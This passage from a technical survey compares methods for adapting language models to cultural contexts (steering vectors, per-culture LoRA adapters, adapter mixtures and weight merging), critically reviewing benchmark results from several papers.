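The loss has no term that forces v itself to be sparse, so training can use all of its entries. For Gemma 2 2B there are about 65,000, 28 times as many as in BiPO's vector. YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps, whereas BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues credit the SAE's cleaner features for the faster drop, but having more numbers to adjust might also have helped. Training takes only about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

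### Fifteen cultural contexts in five languages

To test fine distinctions, the researchers built a benchmark that compares countries within a language:

- English: Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States
- Spanish: Bolivia, Mexico and Spain
- Portuguese: Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal
- Arabic: Egypt, the Levant, Morocco and Saudi Arabia
- Hindi: India and Nepal

The 45,354 items cover 52 everyday topics, such as weekend breakfasts, inheritance and mourning. One question is what families usually have for dessert after lunch. The American answer is cookies, brownies, ice cream or fresh fruit, while the British answer is fruit crumble with custard. Each question is written in the same language with and without the country's name, which avoids the language mismatch in Veselovsky and colleagues' measure of the explicit-implicit localization gap.

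The researchers wrote the seed questions by hand, but the answers are less well grounded because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them in the role of a cultural expert for each country. An answer about Bolivia therefore counts as correct if it matches what Gemini wrote about Bolivia. Gemini also wrote each answer in the country's own dialect, and dialect serves as a clue in questions that don't name a country. A vector could therefore score well by steering the model toward Egyptian wording rather than Egyptian customs.

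For the comparison, the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B at layer 15, which they chose with activation patching. For the larger Gemma 2 9B the same method pointed to layer 28, within the range that Veselovsky and colleagues had found. Besides CAA and BiPO, they included Sparse Activation Steering (SAS), which averages SAE features over contrasting texts and does not train the vector. The four methods thus cover every combination of dense or sparse and averaged or trained. Accuracy on a mix of questions with and without the country's name was:

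| Language | No steering | CAA (dense, averaged) | SAS (sparse, averaged) | BiPO (dense, trained) | YaPO (sparse, trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| Spanish | 24.8% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 29.2% | 39.3% |
| Portuguese | 24.1% | 41.0% | 39.4% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| Arabic | 19.3% | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Hindi | 31.0% | 50.2% | 41.6% | 32.3% | 56.8% |

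YaPO has the best average in every language. Over the fifteen contexts, it raises accuracy from 26.2% to 40.5%. CAA achieves about three quarters of that gain, reaching 37.1%. SAS, which uses sparse features without training, reaches 36.4%, so sparse features alone bring no overall benefit over CAA. BiPO, which uses training without sparse features, does worst of the four at 29.7%, possibly because its training had not converged.

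The averages hide larger differences between countries, as the full results for Portuguese and Arabic illustrate:

| Context | No steering | CAA | SAS | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 19.9% | 42.0% | 19.9% | 27.3% | 39.1% |
| Mozambique | 20.2% | 36.9% | 46.0% | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Portugal | 32.2% | 44.1% | 52.2% | 34.5% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | 36.1% | 44.7% | 37.5% | 42.2% | 50.2% |
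| Saudi Arabia | 17.1% | 14.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Levant | 12.4% | 10.4% | 13.4% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| Morocco | 11.6% | 10.8% | 19.5% | 13.8% | 13.6% |

YaPO scores highest in ten of the fifteen contexts. CAA beats it for Brazil, and SAS beats it by 14 points for Mozambique. In Arabic, YaPO does well for Egypt, but its lead over SAS or BiPO is less than a point for Saudi Arabia and the Levant. The scores for the Levant and Morocco are below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

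The results for English and Spanish better support the claim about closely related cultures. CAA scores higher than YaPO for the United States (66.2% to 57.5%) and Spain (59.6% to 52.3%). YaPO scores higher by between 3 and 12 points for the United Kingdom, Australia, Mexico and Bolivia, where the unsteered model does worse. A trained sparse vector seems to help most where the model would otherwise default to a better-known country with the same language, although Mozambique is a clear exception.

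In raw percentage points, YaPO shrinks the explicit-implicit localization gap from 14 to 12 in English but widens it from 11 to 15 in Spanish and from 4 to 6 in Portuguese, although Bounhar and colleagues write that it "consistently closes" the gap. Their own measure divides the gap by average accuracy, so a method can improve on it by raising accuracy on both kinds of question. By that measure, YaPO improves on the unsteered model in every language, but BiPO's overall figure is slightly better. On questions that don't name the country, CAA beats YaPO in Spanish, 33.9% to 31.8%. For Arabic, the paper lists averages on these questions of 23.4% for BiPO and 22.5% for YaPO, but BiPO's four results average 20.9%.

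On Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers tested only in Arabic, BiPO scores highest on the mixed questions, at 26.5%, compared with 25.6% for YaPO, 25.4% for SAS, 24.9% for CAA and 24.1% without steering. The researchers tuned the steering strength for CAA and SAS but not for BiPO or YaPO, so the two trained methods might do better with tuning. Still, YaPO's gain of 1.5 points over no steering is small for the most elaborate method, and no one has tested it on a larger model.

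YaPO's more practical benefit may be that it is easier to tune. On Gemma 2 2B, CAA and SAS often collapsed at steering strengths above about 0.5, while YaPO stayed stable and did best at 1.5 or 2. None of the methods changed scores much on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The ranking was different on open-ended questions, where BiPO led in Portuguese.

### CultureSteer and word associations

In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a larger steering component on word associations. In a word-association test, people read a cue and give the first words that come to mind. For "red", British participants may think of "see red" and Australians of "red tape". The researchers used millions of these human responses, which are a more reliable target than Gemini's answers. They kept 881 cues common to their four groups: the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania and China.

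Their method, CultureSteer, changes the model's final representation h to

h' = h + εhW_c

where ε is 0.001 and W_c is a trained matrix for culture c. Choosing a culture means choosing its matrix. As with an adapter, what the matrix adds depends on h. The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter on the underlying model.

They trained on 70% of the cues and tested on the rest by ranking candidate words by the probability the model gave them. The score is the share of people's associations that ranked in the top 20, with more weight for the common ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 34.0 without a cultural prompt, 46.5 with a prompt that named the culture and 58.6 with CultureSteer. Its score for China rose less, from 24.0 to 29.8 with the prompt and 33.5 with CultureSteer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, the score for China rose from 24.1 to 42.8 with the prompt and 58.8 with CultureSteer.

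The comparison favors CultureSteer because the prompted models had no training on word associations. Some of the gain must come from learning how people of any culture respond to such a test. British and American participants also share many associations, so a high British score is not in itself evidence that the model has learned what makes British answers different.

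## A separate adapter for each culture

A steering vector built from a model's own activations can bring out only what the model already contains, as *ExpertSteer* (2025) points out. Researchers who train adapters think this limit matters because models may have seen too little text from many cultures. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for cultural content in 5.6 million samples of training and test data. They found it in 65% of their pretraining web text, 12% of an instruction-tuning set and less than 1% of a reasoning set. Their web sample overrepresents smaller languages, so the share in a real training run may well differ. They propose labeling the cultural content in ordinary training data rather than training adapters, and they count it as an advantage that this needs no culture-specific weights.

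Each country gets its own adapter because the same survey question can have opposite answers in two countries. When one set of weights is trained on both, each country's examples partly undo the training on the other's, and the model may settle on an average, which *CuMA* (2026) calls mean collapse. With separate adapters, training on Jordanian examples doesn't change the weights of the American adapter.

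### Fifty survey questions

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, developed an early version of this approach. They chose 50 WVS questions and multiplied them as follows:

1. Take a question and a culture's average answer. To "men make better political leaders than women do", the Arabic answer is "strongly agree" and the English one is "disagree".
2. Have GPT-4 rephrase the question, and drop any version whose embedding is too far from the original's.
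3. Keep five versions and swap some of their words for synonyms, to get two new sentences from each.
4. Attach the original answer to every new sentence.

This gives 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples per culture. The researchers used them to fine-tune GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, at about $6 per model. They made nine models, one per culture, and a unified model, CultureLLM-One, trained on all nine sets with a prefix such as "You are an Arabic chatbot". They defined cultures by language, so the Arabic answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq.

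The models were tested on deciding whether posts in 59 datasets were offensive, hateful, biased or spam, rather than on answering surveys. The score was F1, which is high only if a model catches most offensive posts and flags few harmless ones. The separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, and CultureLLM-One, the unified model, beat it by a little over 4%. Li and colleagues suggest that data from different cultures interfere with each other when one model is trained on all of them.

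The method has clear weaknesses. One published rewording of the question about making one's parents proud uses the phrase bringing "vanity" to them, although 50 human raters gave the rewordings an average of 4.6 out of 5 for similarity. With 1,000 generated examples instead of 500, performance fell on every task, possibly because the model was overfitting to the same 50 opinions. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) criticized the paraphrases as lacking diversity. They replaced them with staged conversations between characters played by a language model, such as the English-speaking Lily and the Arab Abdul, and trained eight models on 41,000 examples. But Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents unless the prompt included the survey answer.

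A more basic question is whether survey answers can teach a model how to judge a post. *CultureLLM* assumes that people's attitudes match their behavior, citing a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, cite the same chapter as evidence that the two often differ. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked them what they would prioritize in concrete situations. The questionnaire answers predicted these priorities only weakly, and the priorities could reverse from one topic to another.

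### Adding articles and norms to the survey

Adilazuarda and colleagues tested whether other kinds of text work better. They trained one rank-64 LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures and loaded the one that matched the culture being tested. The training text came from three sources: CultureLLM's survey examples, Wikipedia articles such as "Culture of Turkey", and etiquette stories from NormAd. In one story, Elena visits a friend and asks whether he needs her to leave at a certain time, and the model must judge whether her behavior is socially acceptable.

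They used the same 59 datasets as *CultureLLM*. The table shows average F1 for the instruction-tuned versions of three models, with a measure of distinctness in brackets:

| Training text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| Survey | 29.6 (0.76) | 39.2 (0.81) | 48.1 (0.92) |
| Wikipedia | 35.4 (0.81) | 36.7 (0.83) | 44.2 (0.89) |
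| NormAd | 38.4 (0.85) | 37.1 (0.79) | 48.3 (0.91) |
| Survey + Wikipedia | 31.2 (0.78) | 37.3 (0.80) | 46.0 (0.90) |
| Survey + NormAd | 40.9 (0.89) | 40.0 (0.83) | 47.7 (0.94) |
| All three | 38.2 (0.76) | 37.9 (0.73) | 44.1 (0.86) |

Training on survey answers alone didn't help any of the three models. Adding NormAd raised Llama's score by 11 points, but no combination of training data raised Gemma's or Qwen's score above that of the untrained model. Part of Llama's gain has little to do with culture, because the model also gave fewer unusable replies, such as repeating the post instead of judging it. These fell from 21% of its replies before training to 9% after training on the survey and NormAd.

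### How distinct the adapters are

If an adapter has learned something specific to Turkey, it should do better on Turkish posts than the other nine adapters do. The distinctness measure, C-DIST, is based on this idea. For each culture, one divides the score of its own adapter by the score of the best adapter on that culture's posts, and then averages over all n cultures:

C-DIST = (1/n) Σ M_ii / max_j M_ji

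M_ji is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's posts. The average is 1 when every culture's own adapter scores highest on its posts. On Arabic posts, Llama's Arabic survey adapter scored 42% as high as its Spanish one, so Arabic contributes 0.42 to the average.

The Spanish survey adapter scored best on posts from eight of the ten cultures. In the paper's full matrix of scores, survey adapters average 0.76 on this scale when they match the posts' culture and 0.72 when they don't, so matching the adapter to the culture made little difference for Llama.

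Adding NormAd raises C-DIST to 0.89, but the wrong adapters also improve, to about 0.81 (after rescaling two columns in which no adapter reaches 1). The right adapter's advantage over a wrong one grows from 0.04 to 0.08, much less than one would expect from the rise in C-DIST, which the paper presents as evidence that such text keeps cultures distinct. Spanish is the only culture whose own adapter ranks first.

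Adding Wikipedia as a third source made the adapters less distinct in all three models, possibly because the sources for the same language can describe different countries. The English survey answers come from the United States, but the Wikipedia article is about England. The Portuguese answers come from Brazil and the article is about Portugal, while the Spanish set combines answers from Argentina and Mexico with an article about Spain. The amount of text also varies widely, with NormAd supplying 239 examples for Arabic but only 27 for Korean.

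### The effect on factual knowledge

Adilazuarda and colleagues ran MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to find out whether cultural training damages other knowledge. The untrained Llama scored 45.4. The survey adapters averaged 42.8, ranging from 40.1 for Portuguese to 46.1 for Greek. Scores varied far more for the base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning. It scored 35.1 before training, 19.7 with the Turkish adapter and 48.7 with the Bengali one. Text about Turkish and Bengali opinions has no obvious bearing on subjects like chemistry, so the differences may come from how training changed the model's choice among the option letters.

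The largest drop is mainly a formatting problem. With adapters trained only on NormAd, the instruction-tuned Llama fell to 19.6, but 72% of its replies contained no valid option letter, and the published scoring code counts such replies as "A". Gemma fell to 8.1, with 83% of replies invalid. Training on all three sources raised Llama to 52.6, above its original score, but this gain is also unlikely to reflect new knowledge, since etiquette stories don't teach subjects such as mathematics. Qwen, which started with better scores, stayed between 67 and 69 whenever the training text included the survey. The paper therefore shows that a cultural adapter can lower a model's score on a factual test, but it gives little evidence that the model loses the facts.

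### Training examples written for the task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, respond to the weak survey results by changing the training data. An answer about the importance of family doesn't tell a model which remarks people find insulting. Their system, CultureManager, instead generates examples of the task itself:

1. Take some unlabeled posts from the task, such as detecting abusive language.
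2. Have GPT-4o write web searches about the task in the given culture, along with broader ones about the culture.
3. Retrieve the top pages from Google and have GPT-4o summarize them.
4. Have GPT-4o turn the summaries into labeled posts in the task's format, half of them positive and half negative.
5. Train one LoRA adapter per culture on about 1,000 such examples.

For instance, a search on Chinese traditional values and gender led to an example about villagers who put their sons' schooling before their daughters'. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on two tasks for each of five cultures. The average F1 scores were:

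| Culture | Untrained | Prompt | Survey | Paraphrased survey | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 61.7 |

CultureManager has the highest score in every row, but it beats prompting by less than three points for Arabic, Bengali and Spanish. The prompt was also strange, since the model had to answer as a married, upper-middle-class man of 50 and write a paragraph of reasoning first. The large Chinese gain comes from the spam detection and gender bias tasks. Spam detection probably depends less on values than on knowing what spam looks like, and the gender bias results varied greatly between training runs.

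Models fine-tuned directly on each task averaged 45.2 over the five cultures, compared with 54.9 for CultureManager, so practice on the task can't fully explain CultureManager's score. The survey data also helped, since training on survey answers and then on the generated examples beat training on either one alone in four of the five cultures.

The researchers repeated part of the test with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. On Arabic, CultureManager scored 67.6, almost the same as prompting (67.2). On Bengali, it raised the score from 33.0 to 50.7. The untrained 8B model had already scored 48.2 on the same tasks, so the adapter may have corrected how the larger model applied the labels rather than filled a gap in its knowledge of a less documented culture.

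### One request from input to answer

CultureManager uses a router to choose an adapter for each input. The router is the original model with a special prompt.

Suppose a forum uses the system to find abusive comments. A user replies to someone in Turkish with "This is my answer to you" and a picture of the "OK" hand sign. As Zhang and colleagues note, the sign means "fine" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey. The request then goes through these steps:

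1. The software sends the comment to the model with no adapter loaded. The prompt lists the five cultures and "Others", and asks which is most relevant given the text's language, expressions and context.
2. The model replies "Turkish".
3. The software loads the Turkish adapter.
4. The software sends the comment again, with an instruction to answer 1 if it contains abusive language and 0 if it doesn't.
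5. If training has taught the adapter what the sign means in Turkey, the model answers 1, and the forum can hide the comment.

Suppose the same user writes the comment in English. Nothing in the text now indicates Turkey, so the router may well choose "Others". If it does, the software loads no adapter, the original model probably reads the hand sign as friendly, and the insult stays on the page.

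The router picked the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but less often for spam, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to spam's weaker link to culture. This was an easy test, because the five cultures write in five different languages, so recognizing the language is nearly enough to identify the culture. The researchers also tested the router on CulturalBench, where questions often name the country. Telling a Mexican post from an Argentine one, or identifying the culture of a Turkish user who writes in English, would be harder.

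The paper gives no separate scores for inputs sent to the wrong adapter. The matrix from Adilazuarda and colleagues suggests that a wrong choice can lower scores a lot or not at all, although they trained their adapters on different data. With the survey and NormAd adapters, the Bengali adapter scored 41% as high as the best one on Turkish posts, while the Portuguese adapter scored slightly higher than the Turkish one.

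A router that occasionally picks the wrong adapter barely lowers average accuracy. If the right adapter judged 80% of posts correctly and a wrong one 50%, a router that chose the right adapter 95% of the time would give 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5%. But the mistakes are likely to fall mostly on the same people, such as emigrants and anyone else whose writing doesn't reveal their background. An operator who already knows the user's country can avoid the problem by choosing the adapter directly.

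### What an adapter can add, and what it needs

In principle, an adapter can supply knowledge that the model lacks. If no pretraining text explained the Turkish meaning of the hand sign, a vector averaged from the model's activations could not capture it, but training could store it in the adapter's matrices. Researchers can also train a steering vector, as Bounhar and colleagues did, but a vector has little room for facts.

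By a rough estimate, an adapter can hold far more information than a steering vector. Language models trained from scratch store about 3.6 bits per weight, a figure that *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites from earlier work. If the same rate applied to steering vectors and adapters, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold less than two kilobytes. A rank-64 adapter for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix could hold about 236 kilobytes, and adapters usually cover many matrices.

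It is less clear whether cultural adapters add knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts a fact as new only if the model could not answer the question before training. Neither Adilazuarda and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues sorted their test items this way, so their gains could come from new knowledge, knowledge the model already had, or better handling of the task.

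Every new culture also needs its own data. Survey answers are the cheapest source, and they work when the goal is to match a survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele used them to reduce a Polish model's misfit with WVS answers by 16.8% for the five demographic groups they targeted, although other groups then had the worst misfit. Generated examples are nearly as cheap, but nobody checked CultureManager's individually, so its Turkish adapter learns GPT-4o's description of Turkey. Data from people in each culture would be better but costs much more to collect. Yao and colleagues recruited over 150 participants per culture and have covered four cultures so far.

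Giving each culture its own adapter also means assuming that each request belongs to one culture. A request from a Turkish speaker who grew up in Germany might need two adapters at once. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) notes that combining LoRA adapters cleanly is still difficult.

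## One model for many cultures: shared adapters, mixtures and merged weights

Each separate adapter also has to learn on its own what the cultures have in common, which may be a lot. In tests by Adilazuarda and colleagues, the Spanish survey adapter did best on posts from eight of ten cultures, so much of what it had learned was not specific to Spanish speakers. A model trained on all the cultures at once can learn what they share from far more examples, and it needs no router to choose an adapter.

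### One adapter against several

In *CultureLLM*, separate models gained about twice as much as a single shared one. Two comparisons from 2026 are kinder to sharing.

The first comes from a competition on value judgments in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. The Chinese and Indonesian questions describe a dilemma with four options. The Sri Lankan ones give two statements in Sinhala, and the model must decide whether each is acceptable. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways, with prompts written for each country. The accuracies were:

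| Adapters | Chinese | Indonesian | Sri Lankan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per country | 0.788 | 0.687 | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| One shared | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.890 | 0.796 |

The shared adapter's training data included 85 extra Sinhala questions adapted from a general-knowledge test. Without them, it scored 0.873 on the Sri Lankan questions, which would lower its average to 0.791. The Indonesian gain is also uncertain. Showing each training question with its options in four different orders raised the shared adapter's Indonesian score from 0.689 to 0.715, but Kotalawala and Jayatilleke do not state whether they trained the separate Indonesian adapter the same way.

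The Sri Lankan gain is still about four points. It makes sense that this gain is the largest, because Sri Lanka had only 203 original training questions, compared with 366 for Indonesia and 790 for China, where sharing made almost no difference. An adapter with few examples of its own can benefit from other countries' examples, even if it only learns from them how to answer this kind of question.

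The second comparison concerns cultural knowledge. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, trained adapters for ten languages, from Korean to Arabic, to choose between local and Western foods, drinks and names. After "A representative Korean dessert drink", the model should prefer sikhye, a sweet rice drink, to espresso. After "Alone at home, drinking", it should have no preference. The score of an item e in a context c is

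s(e | c) = log P(e | c) − log P(e)

where P(e) is the original model's probability for the item without any context. Subtracting it keeps "espresso" from winning just because it is a common word. The Cultural Bias Score is then the percentage of local-Western pairs in which the Western item scores higher. With two Korean and two Western drinks there are four pairs, so if a Western drink wins only one of them, the score is 25. The ideal score is 0 when the context contains a cultural cue and 50 when it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the ten languages, the results were:

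| Model | With a cue (ideal 0) | Without a cue (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Ten separate adapters | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| One joint adapter | 17.2 | 56.2 |

With a cue, the joint adapter gains 19.2 points, or 91% of the 21.2 points that the separate adapters gain. Without a cue, it replaces a mild preference for local items with an equally mild one for Western items. Sharing explains only part of this change, because Lee and colleagues had adjusted the training objective for four of the ten languages. With the default settings, which the joint adapter also used, the separate adapters averaged 53.5. The remaining difference is 2.7 points, not much larger than the standard errors of about 1.5.

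These adapters may be easy to share because they mainly lower the scores of Western items, and ruling out an item such as espresso is much the same task in Korean as in Arabic. When the context contained a cue, training the separate adapters raised the scores of local items by only 0.21 on average, but it lowered the scores of Western items by 6.87, making them roughly a thousand times less likely. As with the "universal" steering vector, a model could do well here by learning when to avoid Western answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test aligning several non-Western cultures at once.

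### Mean collapse and a mixture of adapters

Sharing should be harder when cultures give opposite answers to the same question, because of the risk of mean collapse, where the model averages the answers. Suppose half the training answers on a ten-point scale are 2s from one country and the other half are 8s from another. A model limited to a single bell curve fits these answers best by centering the curve on 5, which nobody chose. *CuMA* proves this, but only for a simplified model. A language model gives each answer its own probability, so it can split the probability between 2 and 8, and if the prompt names the country, it can learn which answer to give. Experiments are needed to show whether it collapses in practice.

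CuMA, the system, is a compromise between one adapter and many. It has eight adapters, none of which belongs to a particular country, and a router that blends two of them:

1. The software writes the user's profile as a phrase, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and an embedding model turns it into a vector d.
2. At a given layer, the router joins d to the activation h and multiplies the result by a trained matrix, which gives each adapter a score: s = W_r[h, d].
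3. The router keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1: g_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)).
4. The layer adds the two adapters' outputs to its own in those proportions:

h' = Wh + g₁B₁A₁h + g₂B₂A₂h

If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. CultureManager's router predicts the culture from the text and loads one adapter, whereas this router receives the profile and can use the same adapter for several countries with different weights. After training, the router tended to use similar adapters for countries in the same region of the Inglehart-Welzel map, although it had never received the map.

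The researchers tested it on WorldValuesBench, in which a model predicts how a person with a given profile answered a World Values Survey question. They measured accuracy and how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the distribution of human answers. A lower distance is better.

| Method | Weights trained | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Distance | Qwen3 8B: accuracy | Distance |
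|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 32.4% | 0.40 | 31.7% | 0.39 |
| Persona prompt | 0 | 37.1% | 0.31 | 34.9% | 0.29 |
| One LoRA adapter | 0.37% | 34.3% | 0.25 | 40.1% | 0.27 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.3% | 0.22 | 45.5% | 0.22 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 48.9% | 0.19 | 49.0% | 0.20 |
| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.5% | 0.19 | 50.6% | 0.19 |

The larger CuMA has eleven times as many trainable weights as the single adapter, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of routing. Full fine-tuning is a better baseline because it can change every weight, and it still scores about five points lower than CuMA. The most informative test removed the profile from Qwen's router but left it in the prompt. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 47.1%, still higher than with full fine-tuning. Routing by profile therefore accounts for about 3.6 points of CuMA's 10.6-point lead over the single adapter.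 The rest comes from having a mixture at all or from its extra weights.

The evidence for mean collapse is mixed. The single adapter brought Llama's probabilities much closer to the human distribution but hardly improved its accuracy, as one would expect from a model that spreads probability across several answers. But full fine-tuning, which also uses one set of weights for everyone, raised accuracy by 13 points. The paper also cites CuMA's more decisive predictions, which have an entropy of 1.17 compared with about 1.38 for single adapters. This is weak evidence by itself, because people with the same profile disagree and a good model's predictions should reflect that.

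A mixture can also serve groups that it never saw in training. On profiles held out of training, CuMA's accuracy was 48.1%, 2.5 points lower than with full training, while the single adapter's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 32.4%. The paper's main results do not include a separate adapter for each country, so they show that a mixture can beat one shared adapter but not that it beats many separate ones. CuMA also requires details about the user, such as religion and age, that many people would rather not tell a chatbot.

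### Adding weights together

Merging combines separately trained models into one, without further training. It usually starts with task vectors. A task vector τ is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base

For a LoRA adapter, the task vector of a matrix W is simply the product BA. To merge several models, one multiplies each task vector by a number λ and adds them all to the original weights:

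θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

It is not obvious that this should work, since the average of two good models could easily be a bad one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that it depends on a common starting point. Two networks trained from scratch may use the same unit for unrelated purposes, so averaging their weights mixes up their functions. Models fine-tuned from the same original mostly keep each unit's role and stay close together. If both are near a minimum of their error and the error surface is smooth, the average of the two satisfies

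error of the average − average of the errors ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the surface curves. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the possible damage.

Damage occurs when two task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions. Here is an example with three weights, all of which are 1.0 in the original model:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
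| Turkish task vector | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Japanese task vector | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Change with λ = 0.5 for both | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Change with TIES | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Both models increase the first weight, so the merged model does too. They change the second weight in opposite directions, and simple addition leaves +0.1, which suits neither. Only the Japanese model changes the third weight, and the merge halves that change. TIES, a popular method, reduces these losses by setting the smallest changes to zero, finding the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averaging only the changes with that sign.

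TIES restores the third weight to its full Japanese value, but for the second it keeps changes in one direction and discards changes in the other. If the Japanese model needed that weight to go down, the merged model loses that change. This is a drawback for cultural values, because TIES will tend to favor the culture whose training changed the weights most.

### A test with music

Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025), in *CultureMERT*, compared merging with joint training on the same data. Starting from MERT, a model with 95 million weights trained mostly on Western recordings, they trained four copies, one each on Turkish makam, Hindustani, Carnatic and Greek music. The Greek copy got 50 hours of music and the others got 200 hours each. They trained a fifth copy, CultureMERT, on all 650 hours. To make the merged model, they added the four copies' task vectors to MERT with λ = 0.2.

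To test the models, the researchers froze them and trained a small classifier on their output to predict labels such as each recording's instruments and melodic mode. The score is the chance, in percent, that the classifier ranks a recording with a given label above one without it, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | Turkish | Hindustani | Carnatic | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | 83.2 | 82.4 | 74.9 | 85.7 |
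| Trained on that tradition only | 88.7 | 87.4 | 78.8 | 85.0 |
| Trained on all four | 89.6 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 86.9 |
| Merged | 89.0 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

Pooling helped every tradition, and merging did nearly as well as joint training. Averaged over all the tests, including two of Western music and a second measure, the merged model scored 69.1 and the jointly trained one 69.3, compared with 66.1 for MERT. The smallest dataset, Greek music, again gained the most from pooling, and training on it alone made the model slightly worse at Greek music. The traditions also have much in common. The model trained only on Carnatic music, from southern India, scored 88.4 on the Turkish recordings, almost as high as the model trained on Turkish music.

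However, the merged model scored lower than joint training on Hindustani music by the second measure, average precision (59.3 against 63.5). Kanatas and colleagues also tried seven values of λ and kept the best, apparently judging by the same tests. A value of 1.0 gave poor results on every test.

The experiment is clean because it needs neither prompts nor a language model as judge. But learning to recognize a Turkish mode doesn't conflict with recognizing an Indian one, whereas people in two countries can disagree about whether most people can be trusted.

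### When the models disagree about the output

Translation has a similar conflict, since the same English sentence must become Hindi in one model and Bengali in another. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fully fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 3B for each direction of translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, using millions of sentences per copy. They then merged the four models that translate into English, and separately the four that translate from it. The table gives average scores on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. "Best merge" is the best of four merging methods.

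| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 22.9 |
| Best merge | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| TIES merge | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| Joint training | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Separate models | 58.5 | 51.6 |

Merging keeps more than half of the improvement and beats joint training when all the models write English, but it loses nearly all of the improvement when they write different languages. In that second case, TIES leaves the model far worse than it was at the start.

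To check whether the model was simply too small for four languages, Gain and colleagues repeated the experiment with translation from English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already handled better. Joint training averaged 52.8, the same as the separate models. The best merge reached only 48.8, compared with 46.6 for the original. One set of weights can evidently hold all four languages, but adding up the task vectors doesn't produce those weights.

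To find out why, the researchers also compared the separately trained models. The same neurons were active about equally often in all of them, so the languages had not moved into different neurons. But the patterns of activity just before the output differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the last layers of models that write different Indian languages had a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.25, compared with 0.78 to 0.89 for models that write English. Averaging therefore combines the same neurons even though they have different functions in each model. Restoring the target language's own upper layers improved the translations.

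LoRA adapters did even worse when merged. Adapters for translating from English averaged 51.9 on chrF when loaded one at a time, but scored below 1 after merging. A developer who already has good adapters for several countries therefore has little reason to merge them this way.

Merging across languages can succeed, though. In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 base models on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish text, then merged them with the chat versions of the same models. The merged models followed instructions in the new languages, and a single merge could cover several of them. A likely reason is that these models learned from general text with a little English mixed in, whereas the translation models had each learned to write one language and almost nothing else. For example, a model trained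 on English-to-Hindi translation scored below 1 on the other three languages.

It is hard to tell which case cultural values resemble. Models that all answer a survey in English share an output language, which helped in the translation tests. But a Norwegian model and a Peruvian one must give different answers to the same question, much like the translation models that failed.

### From continents to countries

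Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Palette*, tried merging on cultural values. They compare it to mixing paint, with five continents as the primary colors and countries as the blends:

1. GPT-4o answers 7,805 questions five times, once for each continent.
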